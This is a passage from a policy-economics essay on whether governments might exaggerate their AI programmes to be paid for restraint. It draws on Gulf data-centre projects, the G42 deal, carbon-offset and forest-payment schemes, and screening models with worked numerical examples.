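The site is part of a campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The campus should eventually reach 5 GW and be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building the first part, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Its first 200 MW was due in 2026, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the Emirati president's website. The Times of Israel reported that the opening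 phase would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips, as many as the invented government promised.

The National reported in *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) that a shipment reached the country in May 2026, although Microsoft already had thousands of Nvidia chips there. In late November Epoch AI still counted no working capacity at Stargate UAE, but it expected 200 MW in December and the full gigawatt in early 2028. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, so some chips may already have been running.

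Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials will now probably spread the campus's later stages across the country and may put some underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That would make the programme safer but harder for outsiders to measure. G42 said work was going as planned.

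Saudi Arabia's programme centres on Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. Humain plans more than 6 GW of data centre capacity, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Some of its systems, using chips from the American company AMD, were serving customers by September 2026, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). That month Humain also started work on a campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026) and had a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

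| Project | Announced capacity | Current or next stage | Stage as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 200 MW due in 2026 | 4% |
| Humain campus at Oxagon | 1.5 GW | 100 MW under construction | 7% |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Up to 250 MW from 2027 | 25% |
| Humain 6 GW campus | 6 GW | Contractor involved at an early stage | 0% |

Companies build large data centres in stages, so a small first stage doesn't make the announced total false. A fairer test is to compare what a state has built with what it promised to have built by now. The UAE will be roughly on schedule if its 200 MW opens in December, and most of Humain's capacity is not due until 2027 or later. It is too early to tell whether either plan is inflated.

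### Money and audiences

Financing can show sooner how firm a plan is. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE's gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion. At that price, 6 GW would cost about $227 billion, and the initial sum would cover roughly 1% of it. The sovereign wealth fund could add much more, but the known funding is still far below the plan's likely cost. A company looking for investors also has reason to announce a large plan even if no government would ever pay to stop it.

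In October 2026 Humain was still looking for a builder for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract at about $1 billion, which presumably excludes the chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is equivalent to $3.8 billion per 100 MW. If the two figures are comparable, the building accounts for only about a quarter of the cost. A state exaggerating its programme could therefore put up a convincing building and delay buying chips until it knew whether anyone would pay it to stop. Saudi Arabia does not seem to be doing this, since it already has chips in use and has ordered more.

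Much of the new capacity will serve foreign companies. In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the total at about 27,000 chips, with the first due in late 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE by November 2025 and used them to offer customers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

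A country can host a huge data centre without having a frontier AI programme of its own. If a payer paid the UAE for restraint because of Stargate UAE, the deal might only close a site that OpenAI could replace elsewhere. Even when all the announced capacity exists, the total can overstate what the host government could build by itself.

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by an American think tank, nonetheless concludes that few governments are as serious about AI as the UAE's, and estimates Emirati investment at tens of billions of dollars, possibly more than a hundred billion. The report draws on a visit in late 2024 that included a data-centre tour and interviews with officials, though the UAE's embassy arranged some of the meetings. It found that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times the data-centre capacity in its agreement with Microsoft. That may be a sincere ambition,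 but the range is too wide for a payer to judge what the UAE would build if it were not paid for restraint.

### What G42 gave up

The closest thing so far to payment for restraint is a deal in which G42 gave up Chinese technology and gained American investment and chips. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's choices are close to state policy.

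In November 2023 The New York Times reported on G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, which is under American sanctions. Weeks later G42 said it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in the company, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft says the deal is backed by a binding agreement on security and compliance with trade law, which the two companies developed in consultation with the American and UAE governments. Late in 2024 the United States reportedly allowed the export of advanced chips to a site that Microsoft operates in the UAE.

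The 2025 campus deal applied the same exchange to the whole country. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to American chips. In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and two Emirati AI companies receive advanced chips without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, requires the companies to become American by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

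G42 gave up a group of suppliers, which is not restraint in frontier AI, and stands to gain far more computing power. Fortune reported in 2025 that the UAE's access to chips was also tied to a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, more than two and a half times the UAE's annual output. The American government also cited defence cooperation, trade and the UAE's own export controls to justify the 2026 rule. Because the exchange included so much else, nobody can say what the break with China was worth by itself.

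The arrangement still raised some of the problems that a payment for restraint would. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. But a G42 representative admitted that a sizeable part of the hardware had already lost much of its value. If half the value had gone, scrapping hardware listed at $2 billion would have cost G42 $1 billion, or less if it had meant to replace the machines anyway. The original figure overstates the loss, but it is weak evidence of a bluff because G42's own representative disclosed the fall in value.

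It is also unclear how complete the break was. G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that the same national security adviser oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei. The CSIS analysts also found it odd that China had not complained in public, and suggested there might be a quiet understanding. China may instead have wanted to protect its trade with the UAE, which was worth $82 billion in 2023, excluding oil. The evidence of a break is strongest for the equipment, because outsiders watched it leave, and weaker for the shares, which one state-controlled fund can pass to another.

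G42 had something to give up only because it had worked with Chinese companies. Other governments could conclude that they should sign a contract with Huawei so that Washington will offer them something to end it. An essay from the research group Forethought recommends a version of this to countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It argues that these countries can secure access to American frontier AI only if they can credibly turn to China instead. It does not recommend that they build frontier AI themselves, because catching up would be very hard. The essay is not evidence of what governments do, but a government that followed its advice would have more reason to exaggerate its willingness to work with China than its ability to build a frontier model.

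### Tran's swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that uncertainty about AI benefits "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity that can work with both the United States and China. Nobody can fully explain how advanced models reach their answers, and the two great powers cannot reliably check each other's capabilities or promises. They therefore rely more on audits, certificates and shared rules, which gives influence to countries that can supply them. Uncertainty about which technologies and rules will prevail also gives a country reason to put off choosing a side.

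South Korea is Tran's example of delay. It makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips, and in 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China. When the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea got waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The waivers were valuable, but South Korea might have got them without any ambiguity, because Washington could see how much the restrictions would hurt an ally. By mid-2025 Washington was also signalling that it might withdraw them.

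Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of an American chip-export framework in early 2025 as a success. That tier was for trusted partners, so South Korea seems to have earned its place through alignment more than hedging. The benefit was brief, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, according to the Federal Register.

In Tran's account, Singapore cooperates with each power on selected issues and earns trust through its data centres, audits and certification schemes. This supports openness about rules more than ambiguity about what a state has or intends. Singapore still ran into trouble over chips. In November 2026 Nvidia halted shipments to South-East Asia during an American effort to stop Chinese access to AI technology in Singapore and three of its neighbours, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to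 South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026) reported that the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over fears that it was diverting chips. Megaspeed's conduct is weak evidence of Singapore's own policy, but doubt about where chips end up clearly harms the host country.

India mainly influences how countries discuss AI policy. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it promoted development and inclusion as aims of AI policy, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations. This may be a diplomatic success, but nobody paid India to restrain its AI programme. Tran does not describe India as a leader in frontier models or advanced hardware, so its influence did not depend on claiming to be one.

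These cases support a modest version of Tran's argument, that a country useful to both sides can sometimes win concessions by not committing to either. They do not show governments profiting from exaggerating their AI programmes, because a bluff has to be deliberate and Tran explicitly does not assume that the three governments were following a deliberate strategy.

The UAE, which Tran leaves out, fits only part of the argument. Its ties to China probably gave Washington a reason to bargain, but it gained chips by promising to end the ambiguity about its alignment. In May 2026 its ambassador to Washington said, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying" (Essaid, 2026, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*). The UAE's case resembles Volpe's account of nuclear bargaining, in which a state needs both a believable threat and a believable promise to drop it.

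### How a bid for payment would show

None of these five states is known to have exaggerated an AI programme in order to be paid for restraint. This is only weak evidence that they wouldn't, because nobody is yet known to have offered to pay. At present, their incentives are mostly to look like reliable customers for American chips.

The clearest evidence of deliberate exaggeration would be a private offer to stop an AI programme for a stated price, together with budgets or chip orders showing that the government knew the programme was smaller than it claimed. Neither would be enough alone, because a state with a serious programme might also name a price, and a government with big plans and a small budget might only be optimistic.

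Without such documents, timing could help show whether a state is bluffing. A bluffing state should expand its plans when a payer appears and cut them once the payer has clearly refused, whereas a serious state should keep spending. A cancelled project would still be ambiguous, since a serious state can run out of money, but continued spending with no prospect of payment is hard to explain as a bluff. The UAE kept building Stargate UAE after Iran had named it as a target, which suggests that the UAE really wants the data centre, whether or not it would ever train a frontier model there.

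## How does exaggeration damage a payment scheme?

The best evidence on how exaggeration damages payment schemes comes from climate policy. Since the 2000s, governments and companies have paid factories to destroy greenhouse gases, and landowners and states to leave forests standing. Exaggeration can lead a payer to spend more than the restraint costs, or to pay for restraint that would have happened anyway. It can also attract imitators or lead to overbuilding.

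### From a bad bargain to no bargain

Suppose ten states offer to give up their AI programmes. Four are serious and six are pretenders, but the payer cannot tell them apart, so it makes them all the same offer. It has to offer each state 10, because the serious states refuse anything less. All ten accept. The payer gains 30 from each serious state and 1 from each pretender, for a total of 126. It spends 100, which leaves it 26 better off.

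The payer is already overpaying. The 8 that each pretender gains is an information rent, the amount a state earns above its reservation price because the payer doesn't know its type. The payer gives the six pretenders 60 and gets a benefit worth 6, a loss of 54. Of that, 48 is profit for the pretenders. The other 6 is wasted, because each pretender gives up something worth 2 to itself to provide something worth 1 to the payer.

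Payments to pretenders also lack additionality, meaning they cause almost no restraint that would not have happened anyway. To judge additionality, a payer needs a baseline, the course a programme would have taken without payment. Nobody can observe that course once the payment is made.

News of the scheme then attracts three more pretenders. The payer would now spend 130 to gain 129, so it withdraws the offer. The four serious states also go unpaid and carry on with their programmes. The newcomers would have cost the payer only 27, but by withdrawing it also loses four deals worth 80 to it.

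The scheme collapses at a precise point. If a share s of the states is serious, the average deal is worth 30s + 1(1 − s) to the payer, which must be more than 10:

1 + 29s > 10, so s > 9/29, or about 31%

Four in ten is above this threshold, and four in thirteen (30.8%) is just below it. The payer gains 20 from each serious state and loses 9 on each pretender, so the gain from one serious state covers the losses on two pretenders but not three.

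Serious states can also make the scheme fail by overstating the payment they need. If they convinced the payer that they needed 15, the original ten deals would cost 150 and still bring in only 126. At that price, at least 48% of the states would have to be serious for the payer to break even.

The payer also cannot save the scheme by offering less. If it offered 9, every serious state would leave and only the pretenders would stay. The payer would then pay states that posed little danger while the dangerous programmes continued. This is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the states least worth paying.

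### Bad luck, bad selection and bad behaviour

Carbon offsets raise the same problem. An offset is a credit that a company or government earns by cutting emissions below a baseline and can sell to someone who wants to emit more. Bushnell (2010), in *The Economics of Carbon Offsets*, distinguishes two ways such a market can go wrong. Under adverse selection, the sellers are firms whose emissions would have been low anyway. Under moral hazard, firms change their behaviour to raise their baselines, for example by investing in a dirty plant so that someone will pay them to abandon it. A pretender that only talks up its AI programme causes adverse selection, and one that overbuilds is a case of moral hazard.

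Bushnell also argues that some payments for nothing are less harmful than they look. Suppose a payer expects four of ten states to be serious, but frontier AI turns out to be harder than everyone thought and only one is. The payer spends 100 for a gain of 39. It has wasted a lot of money, but three of the programmes it feared do not exist. Bushnell calls this a "pleasant surprise". The harm is greater when a payer offers 10 but the four serious states need 11. It signs up six pretenders and would record six successful agreements, while all four dangerous programmes go on.

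Bushnell thinks two popular remedies do little about adverse selection. Limiting the number of deals tends to give them to the keenest sellers, who have the least to give up. Discounting every payment because some sellers are presumed false drives out the genuine sellers first. He sees no offsetting benefit in moral hazard.

### Waste gas made to order

The best-documented case of moral hazard involves HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let factories earn credits by burning the gas. Burning one ton earned the same credit as avoiding 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. It cost less than €1 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). A factory could earn more from burning HFC-23 than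 it spent on making the refrigerant.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports an analysis by Kollmuss and Schneider that compared monitoring records from two Russian chemical plants with the plants' earlier output. At first, the crediting rules for HFC-23 included safeguards against making extra waste. The projects dropped those safeguards in June 2011, and in the same quarter waste generation jumped to levels the plants had never reached before. It stayed high. Most of the increase came from generating more waste per ton of product, not from making more product. The same happened with a second gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). Kollmuss and Schneider estimate that the plants received 28–33 million credits too many, or 66–79% of all those issued for periods without safeguards.

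Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud, only point to the timing, and a Russian specialist, Michael Yulkin, rejected the findings, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. The timing is hard to explain without fraud, but it is less clear how much of the extra gas existed. One plant's SF6 waste rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% in 2008–10, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. But that project was developed only in 2011–12 and claimed its credits retroactively, so some of the rise may have happened only on paper. Some HFC-23 records also showed the plants burning more gas than they made, which auditors did not catch. One audit firm had confirmed that the plants were already burning some of their HFC-23 before the scheme, and another later confirmed that they were not.

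Plants in developing countries earned credits under a separate programme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that these plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The programme was announced in 2003, but its rules based each plant's baseline on output up to 2004, so managers had time to raise output. A state that overbuilt its AI programme to raise its baseline would be doing much the same.

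The main rebuttal is *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), which estimates how much each of twelve CDM plants in China and Mexico would have emitted from 2006 to 2013 without the programme. Because the baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, the plants also destroyed a lot of gas without earning credits for it.

| Assumed emissions without the programme | Credited but not real (tons of HFC-23) | Real but not credited (tons of HFC-23) |
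|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 |
| Middle | 5,926 | 5,941 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 |

In the middle case the two errors almost cancel out. But that case rests on one expert's view of how fast a single plant might grow, and the three cases differ so much that the result depends mostly on the choice of baseline. Munnings and colleagues do not claim that the result extends to other kinds of project. It also does not clear the Russian plants, which worked under different rules. It does show that a strict baseline can offset a good deal of cheating when sellers profit so much that they will accept bad terms. Munnings and colleagues find that, even with those baselines, both moral hazard and adverse selection added false credits, and that moral hazard probably added slightly more.

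Buyers paid far too much to have HFC-23 destroyed, and some of the gas they paid to destroy would never have been made without the payments. Much of the restraint was still real, because few plants had any reason to burn the gas unless they were paid, so additionality was not the main problem.

### Forests that nobody was about to cut down

Payments to protect forests have the opposite weakness. Under REDD+, a set of schemes for reducing emissions from deforestation, a project earns credits for the forest it was predicted to lose but didn't. A project that predicts heavier losses therefore has more credits to sell.

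*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions for 27 projects in six countries. It compared deforestation at each site with a synthetic control, a blend of unprotected areas whose earlier deforestation matched the site's own. Only 6 of the 26 usable sites lost significantly less forest than their controls. The 18 projects with enough published data to assess their credits had expected to generate up to 89 million by 2020, but the comparison supported only 5.5 million, about 6%. West and colleagues suggest three causes, which their method cannot separate: honest but poor forecasts, baselines that stayed fixed for ten years, and deliberate inflation.

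Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. They showed that it had compared one project in dense Congolese rainforest mostly with savanna, and that 24 of 30 sites failed stricter tests of how well they matched their comparison areas. They also found calculation errors. Several of these critics had ties to the industry, including one who sat on an advisory group at Verra, which certifies the credits, but their objections still deserve an answer on their merits.

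Correcting the calculations alone raises the share of real credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%. Errors in the satellite data could matter more. Mitchard and colleagues estimate that the data understate success by 17% in wet tropical forest, which would bring the share to about 12%. In drier parts of Africa they estimate 89%, so a project there that looked useless might have worked well.

Later studies support the main finding but give more favourable results for the projects. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), by Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Four in five had protected some forest, but together they had claimed almost eleven times too many credits, and nine large projects accounted for much of the excess, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled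 vital protection of tropical forests*. The study's 2025 preprint attributes the excess to the projects' choice of comparison areas and models. It reports that the choice of forest map does not explain the excess, which weakens the objection about satellite data. A separate team studied 52 projects in 14 countries and estimated that real reductions backed about 13% of tradable credits, according to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre.

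These estimates agree closely enough to establish that the baselines were far too high, but they are much weaker evidence of motive. A project developer who can choose between several defensible forecasts, and earns more from the gloomiest, can set the baseline too high without lying. A government forecasting its own AI programme would have the same freedom.

### Guyana's bargain with Norway

Guyana is the closest parallel to a state selling restraint in AI, because its government negotiated directly with another government over what Guyana might do in future. Forest covers about 85% of the country, and Guyana had cut very little of it when Norway promised in 2009 to pay up to $250 million by 2015 if deforestation stayed low.

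Before the deal, Guyana's government published an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, which projected that if the country pursued its economic interest, deforestation would rise to 4.3% a year and destroy nearly the whole forest in 25 years. McKinsey put the cost to Guyana of leaving the forest alone at $580 million a year. The Rainforest Foundation UK called the deforestation projection wildly inflated, and President Bharrat Jagdeo accused the group of "nitpicking" to attract funding, Kaieteur News (2010) reported. Per Pharo, a Norwegian official, described the scenario as "illustrative but totally unrealistic", according to REDD-Monitor's *It's a mystery why we chose Guyana* (2013).

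The baseline that the two governments agreed on was much lower but still generous.

| | Forest lost per year |
|---|---|
| McKinsey's scenario | 4.3% |
| Agreed reference level | 0.275% |
| Level at which payments stop | 0.1% |
| Level above which payments shrink | 0.056% |
| Historical rate | 0.02% |

The historical rate comes from *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022), which argues that the high reference level made success almost certain. If Guyana lost 0.056% of its forest in a year, it earned credit for saving another 0.219%, even though it was clearing almost three times as much as before. The lower limits on payment reduced this effect somewhat. Norway paid the remaining balance in 2019 even though Guyana had lost more than 0.056% of its forest in several years.

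A reference level equal to the historical rate would have been unfair in another way. Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018), in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, point out that such a rule rewards only countries that have already destroyed a lot of forest. The alternative lets a country claim it is about to start clearing, and they accept that McKinsey's baseline might count as environmental blackmail. Anyone paying for AI restraint would face the same choice with states that have never started a programme.

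The payments may still have worked. In *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) compared Guyana with a synthetic version built from similar countries such as Suriname and Gabon. They estimate that the deal reduced tree cover loss by 35% and kept 12.8 million tons out of the air, at a time when a soaring gold price was driving miners into the forest. If those are tons of carbon dioxide, the full $250 million is about $20 a ton, four times the agreed price of $5.

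They also found that tree loss more than doubled once the payments ended. Guyana's forestry commission disputes this, saying its sharper images show that deforestation stayed low while a severe El Niño killed trees. The economist Tim Laing also noted, in Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019), that Guyana spent little of the money during those years, so it is not obvious how the payments could have held back the miners. The deal probably bought some restraint, but less than its reference level implied.

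### When a payment looks foolish

A payer's parliament or public may end a scheme that is still worth having, because voters can picture a government paying for an empty data centre more easily than a disaster that did not happen. In the running example, the original group of ten leaves the payer 26 better off. Suppose each payment to a pretender has a 10% chance of becoming a scandal, and one scandal is enough to end the scheme. With six pretenders, the chance that the scheme ends this way is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

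After the reports about HFC-23, New Zealand and the European Union barred companies from using the credits to meet their targets. Munnings and colleagues thought the bans were probably unfounded and warned that plants might start releasing the gas again. HFC-23 emissions reached a record in 2019, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The bans may have contributed, although the industry had grown and newer plants had never qualified for credits. The market for voluntary carbon credits has also shrunk, to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion. Buyers who lost confidence in the worst forest projects stopped paying for good ones too.

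The US Congress made fuel oil for North Korea conditional on proof about its nuclear work. Similarly, a legislature that had once paid to halt an imaginary AI programme might refuse to pay to halt a real one.

### Is it worth overpaying to prevent a catastrophe?

A payer might reply that waste hardly matters when the danger is great enough. If stopping a serious state were worth 100 instead of 30, the scheme would survive with only 9% of states serious, and at 1,000 with less than 1%. Climate policy offers some support for this reply. In *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) found that, even at $5 a ton, the carbon saved by the moratorium was worth far more than Norway proposed to pay for it. That is a good bargain to the extent that the prospect of payment led Indonesia to adopt or keep the moratorium.

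This reply is sound for a fixed group of states, but the offer of payment can attract new applicants. At a value of 100, a scheme with four serious states can pay 40 pretenders without making a loss, and more than 40 governments might well apply. At 1,000 it could pay 440, which is more than the number of countries in the world, so pretenders alone could not make it lose money.

Pretenders could still use up the payer's budget. A payer that can afford ten deals, and picks at random from 4 serious states and 40 pretenders, will pay fewer than one serious state on average. If any one of the remaining programmes could cause the catastrophe, stopping one of the four achieves very little, so the great value of preventing the catastrophe cannot justify the payments.

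Overbuilding is a more basic problem, because the damage it does grows with the danger the scheme is meant to prevent. Suppose each pretender builds a real programme to get paid, and 5% of these programmes become as dangerous as a serious one, perhaps because someone kept a copy of the model. If stopping a serious state is worth 1,000, the payer now loses 9 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59 on each pretender. With four serious states, the scheme is worth paying for only if there are at most 67 pretenders, down from 440. Higher stakes raise this limit only slightly. It can never exceed 20 pretenders for each serious state, however terrible the catastrophe, because beyond that the scheme creates more danger than it removes.

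Even a payment that beats doing nothing may be a poor choice if something cheaper would work. I4CE (2014), a French climate institute, estimated that a fund covering only the cost of burning HFC-23 could have paid under $0.20 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent. Since 2020 an international treaty amendment has required its parties to destroy the gas.

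## Can a choice of offers separate serious states from pretenders?

A payer that makes every state the same offer pays pretenders as much as serious states. It could instead offer several packages, designed so that serious states and pretenders choose differently. Economists call this screening, and the set of packages a menu. Car insurers do it when they sell both a cheap policy that leaves drivers to pay the first part of any claim and a more expensive one that covers everything. Drivers who rarely crash tend to buy the cheap policy, so the insurer learns more from their choice than it would from a promise to drive carefully.

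Screening is harder when the payer is buying restraint. The payer cannot identify the serious states with a menu of offers that differ only in how much a state gives up and how much money it gets. Offering benefits that only a serious state can use might work, but the payer has to guess correctly what each type of state values and then refuse to deal with any state that turns the offer down.

### How a menu works

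*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) explains screening with a buyer who orders goods from a producer. The buyer does not know whether the producer's cost per unit is low or high. Suppose the cost is either 2 or 10, and the buyer would like ten units from a low-cost producer but only five from a high-cost one.

If the buyer offered to cover these costs exactly, it would pay 20 for ten units and 50 for five. A low-cost producer would choose the small order, spend 10 on it and keep 40. The buyer therefore has to raise the price of the large order to 60, so that the low-cost producer makes 40 either way. Adding a little more would break the tie. A high-cost producer still chooses the small order, because ten units would cost it 100.

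Under this menu, each type does at least as well with its own package as it would by walking away (the participation conditions) or by taking the package meant for the other type (the incentive-compatibility conditions).

The 40 that the low-cost producer keeps is its information rent. It equals the difference in unit costs, 8, times the five units in the high-cost producer's order. The buyer can therefore reduce the rent by shrinking that order. If it cuts the order to three units, the rent falls to 24. The buyer gives up some goods it wanted, but each producer still chooses the order meant for it.

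### Why the simplest menu fails

In the running example, let q be the share of its programme that a state gives up, from 0 to 1, and let t be the payment. Restraint costs a serious state 10q and a pretender 2q. The payer offers two packages: (q_S, t_S), meant for serious states, and (q_P, t_P), meant for pretenders.

| | Serious state | Pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | t_S − 10q_S ≥ 0 | t_P − 2q_P ≥ 0 |
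| Incentive compatibility | t_S − 10q_S ≥ t_P − 10q_P | t_P − 2q_P ≥ t_S − 2q_S |

Adding the two incentive-compatibility conditions together cancels the payments and leaves

8q_P ≥ 8q_S, so q_P ≥ q_S

Whatever choice of offers the payer makes, a pretender will give up at least as much as a serious state. A pretender loses less by holding back, so any extra payment that persuades a serious state to give up more will persuade a pretender too. The payer wants the opposite, with serious states stopping completely and no deal with pretenders.

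Suppose the payer offers 10 for a full stop, and 8 to any state that admits it has nothing worth stopping. A pretender makes a net gain of 8 either way, so it has no reason to lie. But a serious state gains nothing by stopping, because the payment only offsets what it gives up. It does better by falsely claiming to have nothing worth stopping, since it then collects 8 and keeps its whole programme.

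The payer's best menu turns out to contain a single package. Suppose again that there are four serious states and six pretenders, and that partial restraint is worth 30q and 1q to the payer. It must pay each serious state at least 10q_S. It must pay each pretender 2q_P to cover its costs, plus a rent of 8q_S so that it does not copy the serious states. The payer's total gain is

4(30q_S − 10q_S) + 6(q_P − 2q_P − 8q_S) = 32q_S − 6q_P

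The payer wants q_P to be as small as possible, but q_P cannot be smaller than q_S. The payer therefore sets both to the same value, q, and gains 26q, which is highest when every state stops completely. It offers 10 to everyone and gains 26, as it did without a menu.

Laffont and Martimort call this problem non-responsiveness and credit the name to Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*. That paper's main example is a planner who assigns workers to a firm that is run by its workers, who share its earnings equally. Only the firm knows how productive it is. The planner wants to send more workers to a more productive firm, but that firm's workers have more to lose by sharing with newcomers. A scheme can get honest reports only if it never sends more workers to a more productive firm. In the standard case the planner does best to send the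 same number whatever the firm reports, and the mechanism "does not extract any usable information".

The reversal depends on which states are dangerous. A state with a careless laboratory and little commercial AI might accept 2 to stop, although its restraint is worth 30 to the payer. A state with a careful, profitable programme might need 10 for restraint worth 5. An offer of 3 would then stop the first state but not the second. Guesnerie and Laffont also describe intermediate cases, in which the best scheme separates some types and treats the rest alike. But a menu of money and restraint fails where the programmes the payer most wants to stop are also the hardest to give up.

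Refusing some applicants at random does not help, because the same algebra applies if q is the chance that a deal goes ahead. At a price of 11, a serious state gains 1 from a deal and a pretender gains 9, so if applying costs anything, serious states will stop applying first.

An auction would do worse. *Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services* lists auctions as one of three ways to deal with landowners' hidden costs, along with menus and the use of visible facts that correlate with those costs. But if the payer auctioned four deals, pretenders could bid just over 2 and win all of them.

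### Making an offer harder for pretenders

Theory gives a reason to expect that separating serious states from pretenders will involve some waste. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers two sides that each hide what they would get if talks failed. If this payoff has only two possible values for either side, any procedure that never wastes potential gains must produce the same outcome whatever the two sides report. A payer that wants states to reveal whether they are serious may therefore have to build some loss into its offer.

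In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) defend such burdens in welfare programmes, and call them ordeals. In their example, a payment is worth 100 to one applicant and 10 to another. If applying involves something unpleasant that each considers as bad as losing 11, only the first will apply. Tedious paperwork and requirements to do low-paid work might screen applicants in this way.

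An ordeal of this kind would select the wrong states here, because pretenders gain more from a payment for restraint than serious states do. At a price of 12, a serious state gains 2 and a pretender gains 10. If every applicant had to spend 3 on paperwork, the serious state would drop out and the pretender would stay.

Ordeals in welfare programmes can also drive away the wrong people. *Screening Out the Needy* (2026) studied work requirements in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, using records from five states. It compared people below and above 50, the age at which the requirement ended, in places with and without the rule. The requirement disproportionately removed participants with lower incomes, the people the programme was most meant to reach. The paper notes that a badly targeted ordeal can still be worthwhile if it saves enough money. For a payer trying to buy restraint, such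 savings would not make up for driving away the serious states.

*Screening Frontiers* (2026) derives two tests for an ordeal that a government might add to a tax system. The ordeal must sort people in the right direction, and it must make the tax better at distinguishing them. An ordeal for states could meet the first test only if it were at least 8 worse for a pretender than for a serious state, the same gap that any costly signal needs in the running example.

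The surrender of working assets might create such a gap. The payer could demand a running data centre, the models trained there and the records of their training. A serious state already has these things, and its reservation price of 10 includes their loss. A pretender would have to acquire them first. As with a data centre built for show, it will do so only if they cost less than the 8 it gains from a payment of 10. The demand should therefore include things that take skill and time to produce, such as several generations of models, because a pretender can buy equipment more easily than a history. (Paying by the chip would give states a reason to buy more chips.)

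This requirement would also exclude a serious state that had not yet built anything. That state would continue its programme without a deal, even though programmes may be cheapest to stop early on.

A demonstration of capability would require less of the state. The payer could have observers watch the state's engineers train a model to a set standard. A state with capable engineers might do this cheaply, while a pretender would have to hire a team or pass off a publicly released model as its own. But the test would show only what a state can do, not what it intends to do. In the 1960s Japan could have demonstrated considerable nuclear skill even though it had little wish to build a bomb. Setting a high standard would also make states practise the work the payer wants them to stop, but lowering it would let more pretenders pass.

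### Making states wait

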